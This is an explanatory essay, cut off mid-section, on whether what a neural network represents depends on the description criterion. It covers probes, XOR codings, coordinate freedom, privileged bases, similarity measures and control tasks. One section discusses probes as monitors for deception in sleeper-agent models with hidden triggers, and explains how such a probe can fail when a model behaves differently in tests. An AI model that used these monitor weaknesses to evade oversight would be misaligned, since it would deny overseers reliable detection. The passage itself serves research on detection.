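# Does what a neural network represents depend on how we choose to describe it?

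## What does it mean for a network to represent something?

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of artificial intelligence research that tries to explain how a trained neural network produces its outputs by examining the numbers inside it. Researchers in the field often write that a language model represents the date of an event or the grammatical role of a word, or that a network trained on a board game represents the position of the pieces. A representation claim is a claim that some internal state of the network stands for, encodes or tracks some property. Such claims can help explain what a network does. For example, an internal record of the board would explain a network's success at predicting legal moves, and a fault in that record would explain an error.

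Whether a network represents something can depend on how the researcher describes the network. A more powerful method may find a property that a simple one misses, and two researchers may set different standards for what a state must do to count as a representation. Some of these choices don't affect the answer, but others reverse it.

A neural network computes in stages called layers. Each layer receives a list of numbers, combines them using weights set during training, and passes on a new list. The list a layer produces for a particular input is called its activation, or activation vector. We can picture it as a point in a space with one dimension for each number in the list. A neuron is the unit that produces a single number in the list.

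Researchers study activations mostly by probing and by intervening. A probe is a model they train to predict a property from the activations, without changing the network. The most common kind, a linear probe, multiplies each activation by a learned weight and adds up the results. For a yes-or-no property, it then checks whether the total passes a threshold. A property is decodable by a given family of probes if some probe in that family can predict it. An intervention changes activations while the network is running, for instance by deleting part of them or swapping in the same part from another input, to see how the output changes. Researchers need both methods because a probe shows only what an outside observer can decode from the activations. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, that a layer may hold information left over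 from earlier processing that no later layer uses.

### Vehicle and content

Interpretability researchers usually write about "features", and they use the word both for things inside the network and for properties of its input. The essay *What the hell is a representation, anyway?* collects examples. In an influential 2020 paper on image classifiers, Olah and colleagues wrote that weights connect features, which must then be inside the network, but also that some neurons recognise dog-related features, which are in the picture. In 2022, Elhage and colleagues gave the colour red as an example of a feature in one place and directions in activation space in another.

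Philosophers of mind distinguish between a representation's vehicle and its content. The vehicle is the internal state that does the representing, such as the activity of a neuron or a direction in activation space, and the content is what it represents, such as a dog's head or a positive sentiment. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) argue in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* that this distinction separates two lines of research that the word "feature" conflates. For example, researchers could work out whether single neurons or whole directions in a vision model encode dogs, which is a question about vehicles, without settling exactly what the content is, such as whether the model represents dogs or merely fluffy-looking things.

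*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025), a philosophical paper on what it takes for a network to carry out an algorithm, takes up the philosopher Nicholas Shea's suggestion that vehicles may be sets of points in activation space rather than components in a diagram of the network. On that view, the vehicle for "these two shapes match" could be all the activations on one side of a dividing plane, whichever neurons produce them.

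### Information, usability and use

Disputes about whether a network represents something are often about how strictly to define "represent". *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) sorts the ways philosophers, neuroscientists and computer scientists use the term into three concepts.

In the most permissive sense, a state represents a thing if it carries information about it, meaning that the two are statistically dependent and not by coincidence. A person's heart rate then represents their excitement, and every hidden layer of a network represents the input. Machine learning researchers often use the word this way, which is harmless for many purposes. But this sense cannot single out one content when several things tend to occur together. A cell in the visual cortex that responds to a bright patch beside a dark one carries information about an edge in the image, the boundary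 of an object and the texture of a surface, so it represents all three. This sense also doesn't allow a state to misrepresent something. Someone wearing prism glasses that flip the scene will reach to the wrong side of an object, yet their visual system carries as much information about its position as anyone else's.

On a stricter concept, a system represents something only if it carries usable information about it. The information must bear on the system's goals and be in a format that a later stage could feasibly use. Signals leaving the retina contain enough information to identify the object in view, but extracting the identity takes a great deal of further processing, so in this sense the retina does not represent it. Neuroscientists commonly treat linear decodability as a proxy for a usable format, but Baker and colleagues consider it a rough one. It may be too strict, because single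 neurons can perform non-linear operations, and it may be too lenient, because each neuron connects to only some of the others. Usability also depends on the user, much as an encrypted file represents its original contents only for someone who holds the key, and on the task. Information about the texture of a maze's walls is useless to a rat looking for the way through but valuable to one looking for a place to climb out. When researchers disagree about which decoder or task is appropriate, the usability concept gives them no way to decide.

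The most demanding concept of representation requires that the system use the state. When a monkey watches a field of moving dots and judges their overall direction, many parts of its nervous system carry information about direction, but only some of them influence the judgement. Researchers intervened on the mediotemporal cortex and the monkey's decisions changed, which showed that it is one of the parts that influence the judgement. Evidence of use can still leave open what the state represents. Biologists have known for decades that part of the frog's brain responds to dark moving spots and triggers the snap at prey, but they still dispute whether its activity represents frog food or small moving objects. The answer depends on what determines a state's content in general.

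Baker and colleagues do not rank the three concepts, since each suits a different kind of research. They report an informal poll at a 2024 neuroscience conference, in which some visitors to their poster said they thought about representation in a more demanding sense than the one they used in their published claims, and nobody reported the reverse.

*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) makes finer distinctions, with six levels of claim about a feature. The lowest requires only that some decoder use the activations to predict the property better than guessing without them. Higher levels require that researchers recover the feature's direction, that intervening on the feature change behaviour by the claimed route and, at the top, that the account predict the results of experiments it was not fitted to. Even interpretability researchers use these terms differently.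 Barez and colleagues include causal relevance in their definition of a feature, so a highly accurate probe, which would establish a representation in the permissive sense, identifies only a candidate feature under their definition.

### A layer with two numbers

A small example shows how the verdicts can differ. Suppose a network receives two shapes and then two faces, and must classify whether the pairs are alike, meaning that both match or neither does. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* takes its main example from similar puzzles that psychologists have given to infants and apes. Let *a* be +1 if the shapes match and −1 if they differ, and let *b* record the same for the faces. The correct answer is the product *ab*, which is +1 when both pairs match or both differ. A middle layer of the network outputs the two numbers *a* and *b*, and all four combinations are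 equally likely. Does the layer represent *ab*?

Together, *a* and *b* carry the information, since anyone who knows both can work out their product. But a linear classifier cannot get all four cases right. It computes *w*₁*a* + *w*₂*b* + *c* with fixed weights and outputs +1 when the total is positive. To be correct on (+1, +1) and (−1, −1), it needs *w*₁ + *w*₂ + *c* > 0 and −*w*₁ − *w*₂ + *c* > 0, and adding these gives *c* > 0. To be correct on the two mixed pairs, it needs *w*₁ − *w*₂ + *c* ≤ 0 and −*w*₁ + *w*₂ + *c* ≤ 0, and adding these gives *c* ≤ 0. No value of *c* satisfies both, so the classifier gets at least one case wrong. It can get the other three right. For example, a classifier that outputs +1 only when *a* + *b* exceeds 1 is wrong only on (−1, −1).

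A probe that is allowed to multiply its inputs gets all four cases right. The pattern is XOR, or exclusive or, which is true when exactly one of two statements is true. Computer scientists have long known that product terms make it linearly separable. In experiments from *Parity Partition Coding for Sharp Multi-Label Classification* (2019), adding products of features before a classifier's last layer reduced the training needed to reach the same accuracy from seven passes through the data to three.

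Now recode the layer so that it outputs *a* and *ab* instead. The change loses nothing, because *a* times *ab* is *a*²*b*, and *a*² is always 1, so *b* is still there for anyone willing to multiply. But the scores of the best linear classifier change places:

| Property | Layer outputs (*a*, *b*) | Layer outputs (*a*, *ab*) |
|---|---|---|
| *a* | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| *b* | 4 of 4 | 3 of 4 |
| *ab* | 3 of 4 | 4 of 4 |

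Both versions of the layer carry the same information about the same inputs. Whether they represent the same properties depends on which of two valid meanings of "represents" we use. If it means "carries information about", both represent all three properties. If it means "makes available to a linear reader", the original layer represents *b* but not *ab*, and the recoded layer represents *ab* but not *b*.

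We have to look at the later layers to see what the network uses. If the final output depends on *a* alone, the network doesn't use *b* or *ab* under either coding. If the network solves the matching task, its output depends on *b*, and an intervention can show this. Suppose that both pairs match and a researcher forces *b* to −1 in the original layer. The rest of the network then behaves as if the faces differed and gives the wrong answer. This possibility of error is one of three conditions for representation that *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* adopts from the philosopher Harding. The state must carry information about the property, the system must use that information in the task, and the state must be able to misrepresent the property.

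### The description criterion

A claim such as "this layer represents *ab*" is therefore incomplete without a description criterion, a rule for what would make it true. The criterion specifies which internal states are candidates and in which coordinates, and which decoder or intervention must succeed and how well. It also specifies how finely the description divides states and properties, which inputs count, and how often each occurs. Shi and colleagues advise fixing several of these when comparing claims about recoverable features, namely the distribution of the features, the standard of accuracy and the family of decoders.

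Whether *ab* counts as linearly decodable also depends on the choice of inputs. If the pair (−1, −1) never occurred, the linear classifier that outputs +1 when *a* + *b* exceeds 1 would make no errors, and *ab* would count as linearly decodable from the original layer.

Shi and colleagues give an example in which whether a layer counts as representing two properties depends only on how often they occur. Each property is independently present in a fraction *p* of inputs, and the layer's single neuron outputs the value of the first minus the value of the second. A decoder that reads a positive output as the first property and a negative output as the second fails only when both are present and cancel out. It accounts for a share 1 − *p*/(1 − *p*) of the variance in each property, which is about 0.99 when *p* is 0.01 and about 0.57 when *p* is 0.3. If the criterion requires 0.9, this decoder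 passes as long as each property occurs in at most one input in eleven. The best linear decoder stays at 0.5 however rare the properties are, so a poor score from a linear probe does not show that the layer fails to represent a property.

The gap between decoders persists in larger networks. In *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) distinguish storing features as directions in a layer from being able to read them back with a linear map, and prove that linear reading is more demanding. The number of neurons needed grows roughly in proportion to the number of features active at once with the best non-linear methods, but nearly with the square of that number with a single linear map.

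### Probes as monitors for deception

These distinctions matter in practice when developers rely on a probe for safety. One proposal is to run probes on a language model's activations while it works and raise an alarm if they indicate deception. Early results were encouraging. Barez and colleagues describe a 2024 study by MacDiarmid and colleagues of "sleeper agents", models trained to behave well until a trigger in the prompt makes them behave badly. The study built a linear detector from simple contrasting prompts, such as a question about whether the model is doing something dangerous, answered "yes" and then "no". The detector separated triggered from untriggered inputs with a score above 0.99, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. This kind of detection needs only the information concept of representation, so the alarm can be useful even if the network never uses the direction that sets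 it off.

A linear probe that detects no problem is not enough for reassurance, because the relevant property may be present in a form that linear probes miss. A probe can also learn the wrong property. Let *a* now record whether a statement by the model is true, and let *b* record whether the conversation is a test. If researchers collect all their training examples from tests, *b* is always +1, so *a* and *ab* are equal on every example and the data do not favor either one. Outside tests *b* is −1, and a probe that has learned *ab* gets every case backwards.

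This worry is practical, because XOR directions seem to be common in language models. Marks drew attention to them in the 2024 post *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features?*, but left open whether models compute them for a purpose or as an accident of some other useful computation. *Compressed Computation* (2025) offers some reassurance. It analyses a toy network from which a linear probe can read both a property and its XOR with another. Reading the XOR requires much larger weights, up to about 13 compared with 4, and standard training methods penalise large weights, so a probe would tend to learn the plain property. But this is only one toy network, and a developer would still want to test the probe on both values of *b*.

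A probe that tracks falsehood perfectly is still not a lie detector, because jokes, role play and honest errors produce false statements without lying or deception. Williams and colleagues review the standard philosophical accounts, on which to lie is to assert something one does not believe, and to deceive is to cause a false belief on purpose. To call an internal state a belief, we have to show at least that the model uses it as a belief with that content would be used, and no probe score shows that.

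### Four possible verdicts

Once someone asks whether a network represents a property, the inquiry can come out in four ways.

Sometimes the answer does not depend on how we describe the network. Suppose that the layer outputs only *a*. The product *ab* is then equally likely to be +1 or −1 whatever the layer's output, so no decoder can predict it better than chance, and recoding the output does not help. The layer therefore does not represent *ab* under any criterion that requires a representation to carry information about the input.

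Whether a network represents something may have a definite answer once someone states a criterion. For example, the original layer does not represent *ab* if the criterion is that *ab* must be linearly decodable without error over all four pairs, but it does if the probe may multiply. Two researchers who report opposite results may therefore have used different criteria and still agree about the network.

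What a network represents may be underdetermined, meaning that the available evidence fits more than one answer. A researcher might find that a neuron's output equals *a* on every recorded input, but that *b* was +1 each time. The records then fit *a* and *ab* equally well. In this case there is a fact about which one the neuron carries, and a single input with *b* = −1 would reveal it. Real cases are seldom so easy to resolve. Barez and colleagues warn that several explanations of a network can survive extensive reverse engineering and intervention.

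Finally, the answer may be indeterminate, which means that there is no single answer to find, even with all the evidence. The philosopher W. V. Quine made a claim this strong about translation between languages. The two-number layer may be another example. Any two of the properties *a*, *b* and *ab* fix the third, so we can ask which two the layer really stores and which one merely follows from them. Each property is +1 half the time, and each pair is statistically independent, so exchanging the three labels in any order would not change what information the layer carries. If information is all that counts, nothing favours one choice over another. A researcher could try to break the tie by pointing to the neurons, which in the original layer output *a* and *b* but not *ab*. This often doesn't work in trained networks. When Geiger and colleagues trained a network on the matching task, they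 could not find the two match variables in any set of neurons, and found them only after rotating the layer's coordinates.

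## Do a network's activations have preferred coordinates?

The neurons in a layer are an obvious choice of axes for activation space, but other axes are possible, such as the rotated ones Geiger and colleagues needed for the matching task. Statisticians face a similar choice in factor analysis, where rotated factors fit the data equally well. If a network would work just as well with other axes, a finding about a single neuron, or about the angle between two activations, may reflect the axes more than what the network computes.

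### Recoding a layer without changing the output

Suppose that a layer outputs an activation *h*, a column of *d* numbers, and that the next step multiplies it by a matrix of weights *W*. Choose any *d* × *d* matrix *D* that is invertible, meaning that some other matrix *D*⁻¹ undoes its effect. Now replace *h* with *Dh* and *W* with *WD*⁻¹. The next step computes

(*WD*⁻¹)(*Dh*) = *W*(*D*⁻¹*D*)*h* = *Wh*,

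which is what it computed before, so the network's output is the same for every input. This is coordinate freedom. Cain (2026), in *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces*, borrows the physicists' term and calls it gauge freedom.

This freedom matters because researchers often judge how alike two activations are by their cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between them. It is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular. For the activations (1, 0) and (1, 1), it is 1/√2, or about 0.71. If we stretch the second axis tenfold, they become (1, 0) and (1, 10), and their cosine similarity drops to 1/√101, or about 0.10. Suppose the next layer gave the two coordinates weights of 2 and 3, so that its outputs were 2 and 5. Dividing the second weight by ten keeps both outputs the same, since 2 × 1 + 0.3 × 10 = 5. With a suitable *D*, we could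 give these two activations any angle between 0 and 180 degrees.

Recoding a layer's activations *h* as *Dh*, where *D* is an invertible matrix, does not change what a linear probe can decode. A probe with weights *v* computes *v*ᵀ*h*, and a probe with weights (*D*⁻¹)ᵀ*v* computes the same value from *Dh*. For example, we can recode the layer (*a*, *b*) from the matching task as (*a* + *b*, *a* − *b*). Neither neuron now outputs *a* or *b*, but a linear probe can recover both, and it still cannot get *ab* right in all four cases. The earlier recoding to (*a*, *ab*) changed the linear scores because it multiplied *a* by *b*, which no matrix can do.

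Cain measured how much such recodings change similarities in trained networks. In the first experiment, Cain trained a small network on the Digits dataset of handwritten numerals, multiplied its hidden activations by an invertible matrix and adjusted the final classifier to compensate. Every prediction stayed the same, but cosine similarities between pairs of activations changed by 0.13 on average. Cain also compared each activation's ten nearest neighbours before and after the change. The mean overlap, which is the number of neighbours on both lists divided by the number on either, was 0.72. A typical activation therefore kept eight or nine of its ten neighbours, since sharing eight gives an overlap of 8/12, or 0.67, and sharing nine gives 9/11, or 0.82. Cain interprets the 0.72 as meaning that about 28% of neighbours changed, which is too high.

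In a small convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of labelled photographs, the mean cosine change was 0.05. The overlap was again 0.72, and the predictions were again identical. Stronger recodings had larger effects. When the matrix stretched some directions twenty times as much as others, 37% of activations had a new nearest neighbour.

The identical predictions follow from algebra, so the experiments show only how large the distortion is, and that depends on which matrices Cain chose. Cain also tested only two small networks and recoded one hidden layer in each. Larger models have other components that may limit the choice of coordinates.

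### Two models with the same outputs

Coordinate freedom lets us build different networks with identical outputs. Lee and Kondor (2026) consider the converse in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*. They start with two language models, A and B, that give identical outputs on all inputs but may differ in architecture, starting weights and training. Anything we could learn from A's behaviour we could also learn from B's, so an ideal probe trained on A should have a counterpart for B. The models' internals may have little in common, but both end with a readout, a matrix that turns the final activation into a score for each possible output.

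Lee and Kondor prove that at this last stage the models can differ only by a change of coordinates. Let *γ*(*x*) and *γ*\*(*x*) be the final activations of the two models for input *x*, and let *Λ* and *Λ*\* be their readout matrices. The theorem assumes that

- both final activations contain *d* numbers
- the activations of the first model span all *d* dimensions
- both readout matrices have rank *d*, so every direction affects some score
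- the scores agree exactly, *Λ*\**γ*\*(*x*) = *Λγ*(*x*), for every input in the comparison.

Then there is exactly one invertible matrix *G* such that *γ*\*(*x*) = *Gγ*(*x*) for all those inputs.

We can show this by picking *d* outputs whose rows in *Λ* are linearly independent and putting those rows in a square matrix *L*. Under the assumptions, the corresponding rows of *Λ*\* are also independent, and they form a second square matrix *L*\*. Because the scores are equal, *L*\**γ*\*(*x*) = *Lγ*(*x*). *L*\* is invertible, so *γ*\*(*x*) = *L*\*⁻¹*Lγ*(*x*), and *G* is *L*\*⁻¹*L*.

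If the readouts also add a bias, a constant for each output, the two models' activations may be related by an affine map, which is a linear map plus a constant shift. Lee and Kondor also cover models that agree only approximately. If the squared difference between the two sets of scores averages at most *ε*², a linear map aligns the activations with an average squared error of at most *ε*²/*σ*², where *σ* is the smallest factor by which the second readout stretches any direction. This guarantee is weak when the second readout shrinks some direction almost to zero.

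The theorem does not extend to earlier layers. Suppose two networks solve the matching task perfectly. A middle layer in one outputs (*a*, *b*), and a later layer multiplies the two numbers. The corresponding middle layer in the other already outputs (*a*, *ab*). Their final scores can agree on every input, yet no affine map turns (*a*, *b*) into (*a*, *ab*). Lee and Kondor acknowledge that the right changes of coordinates for middle layers may be different or only approximate. They use the affine case to determine which families of probes give the same results in any coordinates.

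### What the architecture rules out

Cain applied *D* to the hidden layer's output, just before a linear classifier. An ordinary network has no separate step there for applying *D*. To make a hidden layer output *Dh*, we have to change the weights that feed it, and these act before the layer's nonlinear function.

A common choice for that function is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves other numbers unchanged. If the layer computes ReLU(*z*), we need a matrix *A* such that ReLU(*Az*) = *D* ReLU(*z*) for every *z*. Stretching an axis tenfold works, because ReLU(10*z*) = 10 ReLU(*z*), so the drop in cosine similarity from 0.71 to 0.10 can happen in an ordinary ReLU network.

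Rotating a layer's values before ReLU can change its outputs in a way that no matrix can undo. ReLU turns both *z* = (1, −1) and *z* = (1, −3) into (1, 0). If we first rotate them by 45 degrees, they become about (1.41, 0) and (2.83, −1.41), and ReLU turns these into (1.41, 0) and (2.83, 0). The second output is now twice the first, so no matrix can map both back to (1, 0).

Godfrey, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations*, worked out which linear changes made before each of several nonlinear functions can be undone by a linear change after it. ReLU allows only reordering the neurons and multiplying each by a positive number, while the sigmoid function allows only reordering. *Interfaces and Modules* (2026) adds that tanh also allows flipping a neuron's sign, and that GELU and SiLU, two smooth alternatives to ReLU, allow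 no rescaling.

Godfrey and colleagues also transformed one layer of a trained image classifier, froze the network up to that point and retrained the rest. Accuracy recovered much better after allowed changes (reordering and rescaling) than after a forbidden one (a random rotation).

ReLU therefore gives the neuron axes a special status, which may help explain why individual neurons in image classifiers are often easier to interpret than random combinations of neurons. In a ReLU version of the ResNet-50 classifier, Godfrey and colleagues found that fewer units matched recognisable visual concepts as they rotated the axes. Single neurons had no such advantage in two networks without a nonlinear function at the layer's output. But independently trained networks differ in more than the order of their neurons. When Godfrey and colleagues joined the early layers of one CIFAR-10 network to the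 later layers of another, reordering and rescaling the neurons' activations at the join lost less than about 10% accuracy at most layers, and an unrestricted linear map lost even less.

### Normalisation and training in language models

Most language models are transformers, whose layers pass information through a shared running total called the residual stream. Layers read from it and write to it through matrices, and no nonlinear function acts on the stream's neurons one at a time. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, therefore expected it to have no privileged basis, meaning no axes more likely than random directions to carry information.

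Normalisation limits the choice of axes. RMSNorm, a common form, divides a layer's activation by its root-mean-square size before the layer uses it. Rotation preserves that size, but stretching an axis changes it by different factors for different inputs, which later weights cannot correct. If RMSNorm uses a single scale for all neurons, we can rotate the residual stream but not stretch one axis relative to another. Cosine similarities are therefore better justified in such a stream than in a ReLU layer. The older layer normalisation also subtracts the average across neurons and gives each neuron its own scale, so it depends slightly on the neuron axes.

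In practice, the stream does have a privileged basis, contrary to expectation. In a model with 200 million parameters, Elhage and colleagues found that 20 to 60 of the stream's 1,280 coordinates took extreme values in a typical layer. They measured this with kurtosis, which is 3 for a bell curve and higher when extreme values are common. If features pointed in random directions, the numbers in an activation should look like draws from a bell curve. The measured kurtosis was far above 3, but it fell to almost exactly 3 when the researchers rotated the activations.

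Elhage and colleagues then looked for the cause of the extreme values. The values remained when they replaced layer normalisation with single-scale RMSNorm. Rotating the whole trained model barely affected its performance, so the model did not need the neuron axes to function. The main remaining possible cause was Adam, the optimiser that updated the weights during training. Adam scales each weight's update using that weight's history of gradients, so its steps depend on the coordinates in which the computer stores the weights.

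Caples and Neuhaus, in *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, tested whether Adam creates preferred coordinates by training the same 12-million-parameter model twice. With Adam, the activations' excess kurtosis (kurtosis minus 3) rose above 100. With stochastic gradient descent, which doesn't favor particular axes, it stayed near 0, although training needed about 16 times as many steps to reach the same loss. *From Attention to Activation* (2024) supports the same explanation. It reports that OrthoAdam, a version of Adam that keeps its running averages in rotated coordinates, almost eliminated the extreme activation values.

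The axes that training favours may therefore depend on the optimiser. Muon, for example, is an optimiser whose variant MuonClip was used to train the Kimi K2 language model. It scales updates along directions computed from a whole matrix of gradients (*Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?*, 2026), so the reason Adam would favour single neurons doesn't apply. Evidence from fine-tuned models is mixed. In *Advancing Model Refinement* (2026), activations had lower kurtosis with Muon on four of eight benchmarks, slightly lower kurtosis with Adam on two, and about the same with either on the other two.

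A favoured axis also doesn't necessarily have a meaning of its own. *S2D* (2026) treats the main directions in a transformer's weights as meaningful but attributes their extreme sizes mostly to optimisation.

### CKA, CCA and whitening

Researchers comparing two layers need a measure that doesn't depend on irrelevant changes of coordinates, but they disagree about which changes are irrelevant. Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) finds a direction in each layer such that the activations along the two directions correlate as strongly as possible across inputs. It then finds further pairs of directions and averages the correlations. Since CCA searches over all linear combinations of neurons, applying an invertible linear transformation to either layer doesn't change the result.

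Centred kernel alignment (CKA) instead compares the similarities between inputs. Let *X* and *Y* hold the activations of the two layers, with a row for each input and a column for each neuron, after subtracting each column's average. Linear CKA is

‖*Y*ᵀ*X*‖² / (‖*X*ᵀ*X*‖ ‖*Y*ᵀ*Y*‖),

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. It depends only on the dot products between inputs within each layer. Rotating a layer preserves them, and scaling the whole layer cancels out, but stretching one axis changes the score.

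Kornblith and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, introduced CKA for comparing networks because they thought CCA ignored too much. They prove that if a layer has at least as many neurons as there are inputs, any measure that ignores all invertible linear changes gives the same score to all layers whose activations are linearly independent. They also argue that scale carries information, because networks that start from different random weights develop similar directions of greatest variation and gradient descent is sensitive to scale.

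But CKA can fall below 1 for two versions of a ReLU network that compute the same function. Armenta (2026), in *Hidden Activations are not Enough I*, considers rescalings of three large image classifiers that leave their outputs exactly the same. On all eight similarity measures that returned a value, the original and rescaled layers came out as less than fully equivalent. Armenta notes that CCA and a weighted variant, PWCCA, would treat them as fully equivalent. Kornblith and colleagues list PWCCA as sensitive to invertible changes, because its weights depend on the coordinates. Both can be right, because when one layer is an invertible recoding of the other, every correlation is 1, so their weighted average is 1 whatever the weights are.

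A measure that is unaffected by both rotations and separate rescalings of the coordinates cannot keep track of scale. Kornblith and colleagues point out that every invertible matrix amounts to a rotation or reflection, a stretch along the axes and another rotation or reflection, so such a measure is unaffected by any invertible matrix. Even a measure that is unaffected only by rotations may miss too much. *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations* (2021) observes that scrambling the order of an image's pixels counts as a rotation, so it doesn't change CKA even though it destroys the spatial layout.

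Whitening multiplies activations by *Σ*<sup>−1/2</sup> before they are compared, where *Σ* is their covariance matrix, so that they vary equally in every direction. If two versions of a layer's activations are related by an invertible matrix, their whitened versions differ by at most a rotation or reflection. Cosine similarities are therefore the same in both, but the individual axes may differ. For two layers of equal width, linear CKA on whitened activations equals the average squared correlation from CCA.

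| Quantity | Each neuron rescaled separately | Layer rotated | Any invertible linear change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best score of an unrestricted linear probe | Same | Same | Same |
| CCA | Same | Same | Same |
| Cosine similarity and linear CKA | Can change | Same | Can change |
| Cosine similarity after whitening | Same | Same | Same |
| What each neuron responds to | Same except for scale | Can change | Can change |

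Cain recommends whitening as one way to choose standard coordinates, but it has drawbacks. In the Digits network, the variance along different directions ranged from about 0.015 to 36.6. Whitening makes these variances equal, so it magnifies the weakest direction, including any noise in it, about fifty times relative to the strongest. The result also depends on which inputs the researcher used to estimate *Σ*.

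Researchers can instead choose axes by their role in the computation. *The Local Interaction Basis* (2024) tests one way to do this. In small arithmetic and image models, the method found features that interacted more sparsely than those from a standard statistical method, but it did not substantially improve interpretability in language models.

Armenta avoids hidden coordinates by describing how the network's output depends on its input near a given point. The resulting matrix is the same for any two networks that compute the same function near that point, with technical exceptions, so it cannot show whether a middle layer stores *b* or *ab*. Armenta also tested the matrix for detecting adversarial inputs, which attackers alter to cause mistakes. Five of six detectors did better with ordinary activations than with the matrix.

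### Does a trained network already have definite coordinates?

A sceptic could object that all these alternatives describe other networks. A trained checkpoint (the saved file of weights) produces one particular *h* for each input. To get *Dh*, we must edit those weights, which makes a different network with the same outputs.

Lee and Kondor reply that fixing a checkpoint does not make its coordinates part of the information it represents. If a probe *f* reads a property from *h*, then after a change of coordinates, a probe that undoes the change and applies *f* gives each input the same score as before. If a researcher allowed only probes that read a single neuron, the property *a* would count as accessible when the layer outputs (*a*, *b*) but not when it outputs (*a* + *b*, *a* − *b*), although both outputs carry the same information.

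This reply works for claims that are supposed to hold in any coordinates, and Lee and Kondor limit it to those claims. The statement that a particular neuron in a particular checkpoint outputs *a* is still true or false. A cosine similarity of 0.71 is also a fact about the checkpoint, but it does not show how similarly the network treats two inputs, because the network could produce the same outputs with a cosine similarity of 0.10.

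The objection is stronger when we ask how training will change the network. In the example with weights 2 and 3, suppose we take one step of gradient descent on the second weight, using the input (1, 1). The step is proportional to the second coordinate of the activation, and the output changes by the step times that coordinate. Stretching the coordinate from 1 to 10 therefore makes the output change 100 times as much, so the two versions of the network, which agreed on every input before the step, no longer do.

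Krishnagopal (2026), in *The Information Geometry of Representation Formation*, deliberately studies networks in the coordinates they were trained in, using a distance that ignores rotations but not stretches. Networks whose activations had taken a more roundabout path during training drifted differently when training continued. The ratio of path length to net displacement helped predict how much they drifted, while net displacement alone did not. Krishnagopal also checked how the distance behaves under recodings that leave a network's output unchanged, but the drift result comes from separately trained networks, so it is only indirect evidence that a checkpoint's coordinates matter. Still, a developer who plans to train a model further has reason to keep track of its coordinates, even if they don't affect what a linear probe can currently decode.

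## Does a successful probe show what a network represents?

Multiplying a layer's activations by an invertible matrix doesn't change the best score a linear probe can get, which makes linear probes a convenient standard. But a linear probe misses the product *ab* in a layer that outputs (*a*, *b*). A probe that can multiply finds *ab*, but its score doesn't show whether the network or the probe computed it. More generally, a probe may be too weak to find a property that is there, or strong enough to compute the property itself.

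Language model researchers argued about this dilemma in 2019 and 2020, mostly using grammatical labels as the probed property. They disagreed about which probes to use and what a probe's score measures.

### Control tasks

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, tried to measure how much a probe can learn by itself. They probed ELMo, a language model from 2018, for parts of speech, using 45 tags such as adjective and singular noun. For the control task, they assigned each word in the vocabulary a random tag, which it kept in every sentence. The random tags follow no grammatical pattern, so a probe can predict them only by identifying each word and memorising its tag. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real tags minus its accuracy on the random ones.

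| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One much smaller hidden layer | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The linear probe was almost as accurate as the largest probe and far more selective. The large probe's extra 0.1 points of accuracy may therefore reflect its own capacity to learn. Dropout, which randomly switches off units during training and is a common way to restrain a probe, did not improve selectivity, but a smaller hidden layer did.

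The linear and large probes also made different mistakes. In company names such as "Environmental Systems Co.", the large probe often labelled "Systems" as a plural proper noun. Hewitt and Liang suspect that it detected the plural ending and the proper noun separately and then combined them, which a linear probe is less able to do. If so, it worked much like a probe that multiplies *a* by *b*.

Selectivity can also change which layer seems to represent parts of speech better. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the word is easier to identify from the first layer, and a probe can often guess the tag from the word. They also tested an untrained network that received ELMo's context-free word embeddings, the vectors ELMo assigns to words before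 it considers the rest of the sentence. Linear probes reached 96.3% on this network, so by accuracy alone, ELMo's second layer would seem to have learned almost nothing about parts of speech. But the probes' selectivity on the untrained network was only 20.6.

The comparison between layers also shows that the control score depends on the activations as well as the probe. Linear probes scored 71.2% on the random tags from the first layer and, by subtraction, 65.2% from the second. This is a weakness in the method, because Hewitt and Liang hold that only the probe can learn a control task. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the same assumption. Its method, which uses a learned prompt instead of a separate classifier, scored 74.48% on random tags, only 19.8 points below its score on real ones. That gap would make it the least selective of the probes compared, although the paper's other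 tests suggested the opposite.

Low selectivity does not show that a probe's success is spurious, either. A harder task is to find the word that each word depends on grammatically. On this task, a probe with two hidden layers reached 93.9% accuracy, while a simpler bilinear probe reached 89.0%. The larger probe's selectivity was only 1.9, but Hewitt and Liang conclude that the simpler probe cannot extract some information about sentence structure.

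Researchers still use control tasks, and now often design them to test for a particular shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict whether a patch, which copies in an internal state from a model's written-out reasoning, will succeed. Patches from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting a state's position. One control therefore shuffles the labels among states at the same position. All 50 main probes did better on the real labels than on the shuffled ones, by an average of 0.284 in AUROC for one model and 0.263 for another. AUROC is the probability that a probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance.

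### The case for the strongest probe

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, rejected the search for a suitably simple probe. They define the aim of probing as estimating the mutual information between a property *T* and an activation *R*,

*I*(*T*; *R*) = *H*(*T*) − *H*(*T* | *R*).

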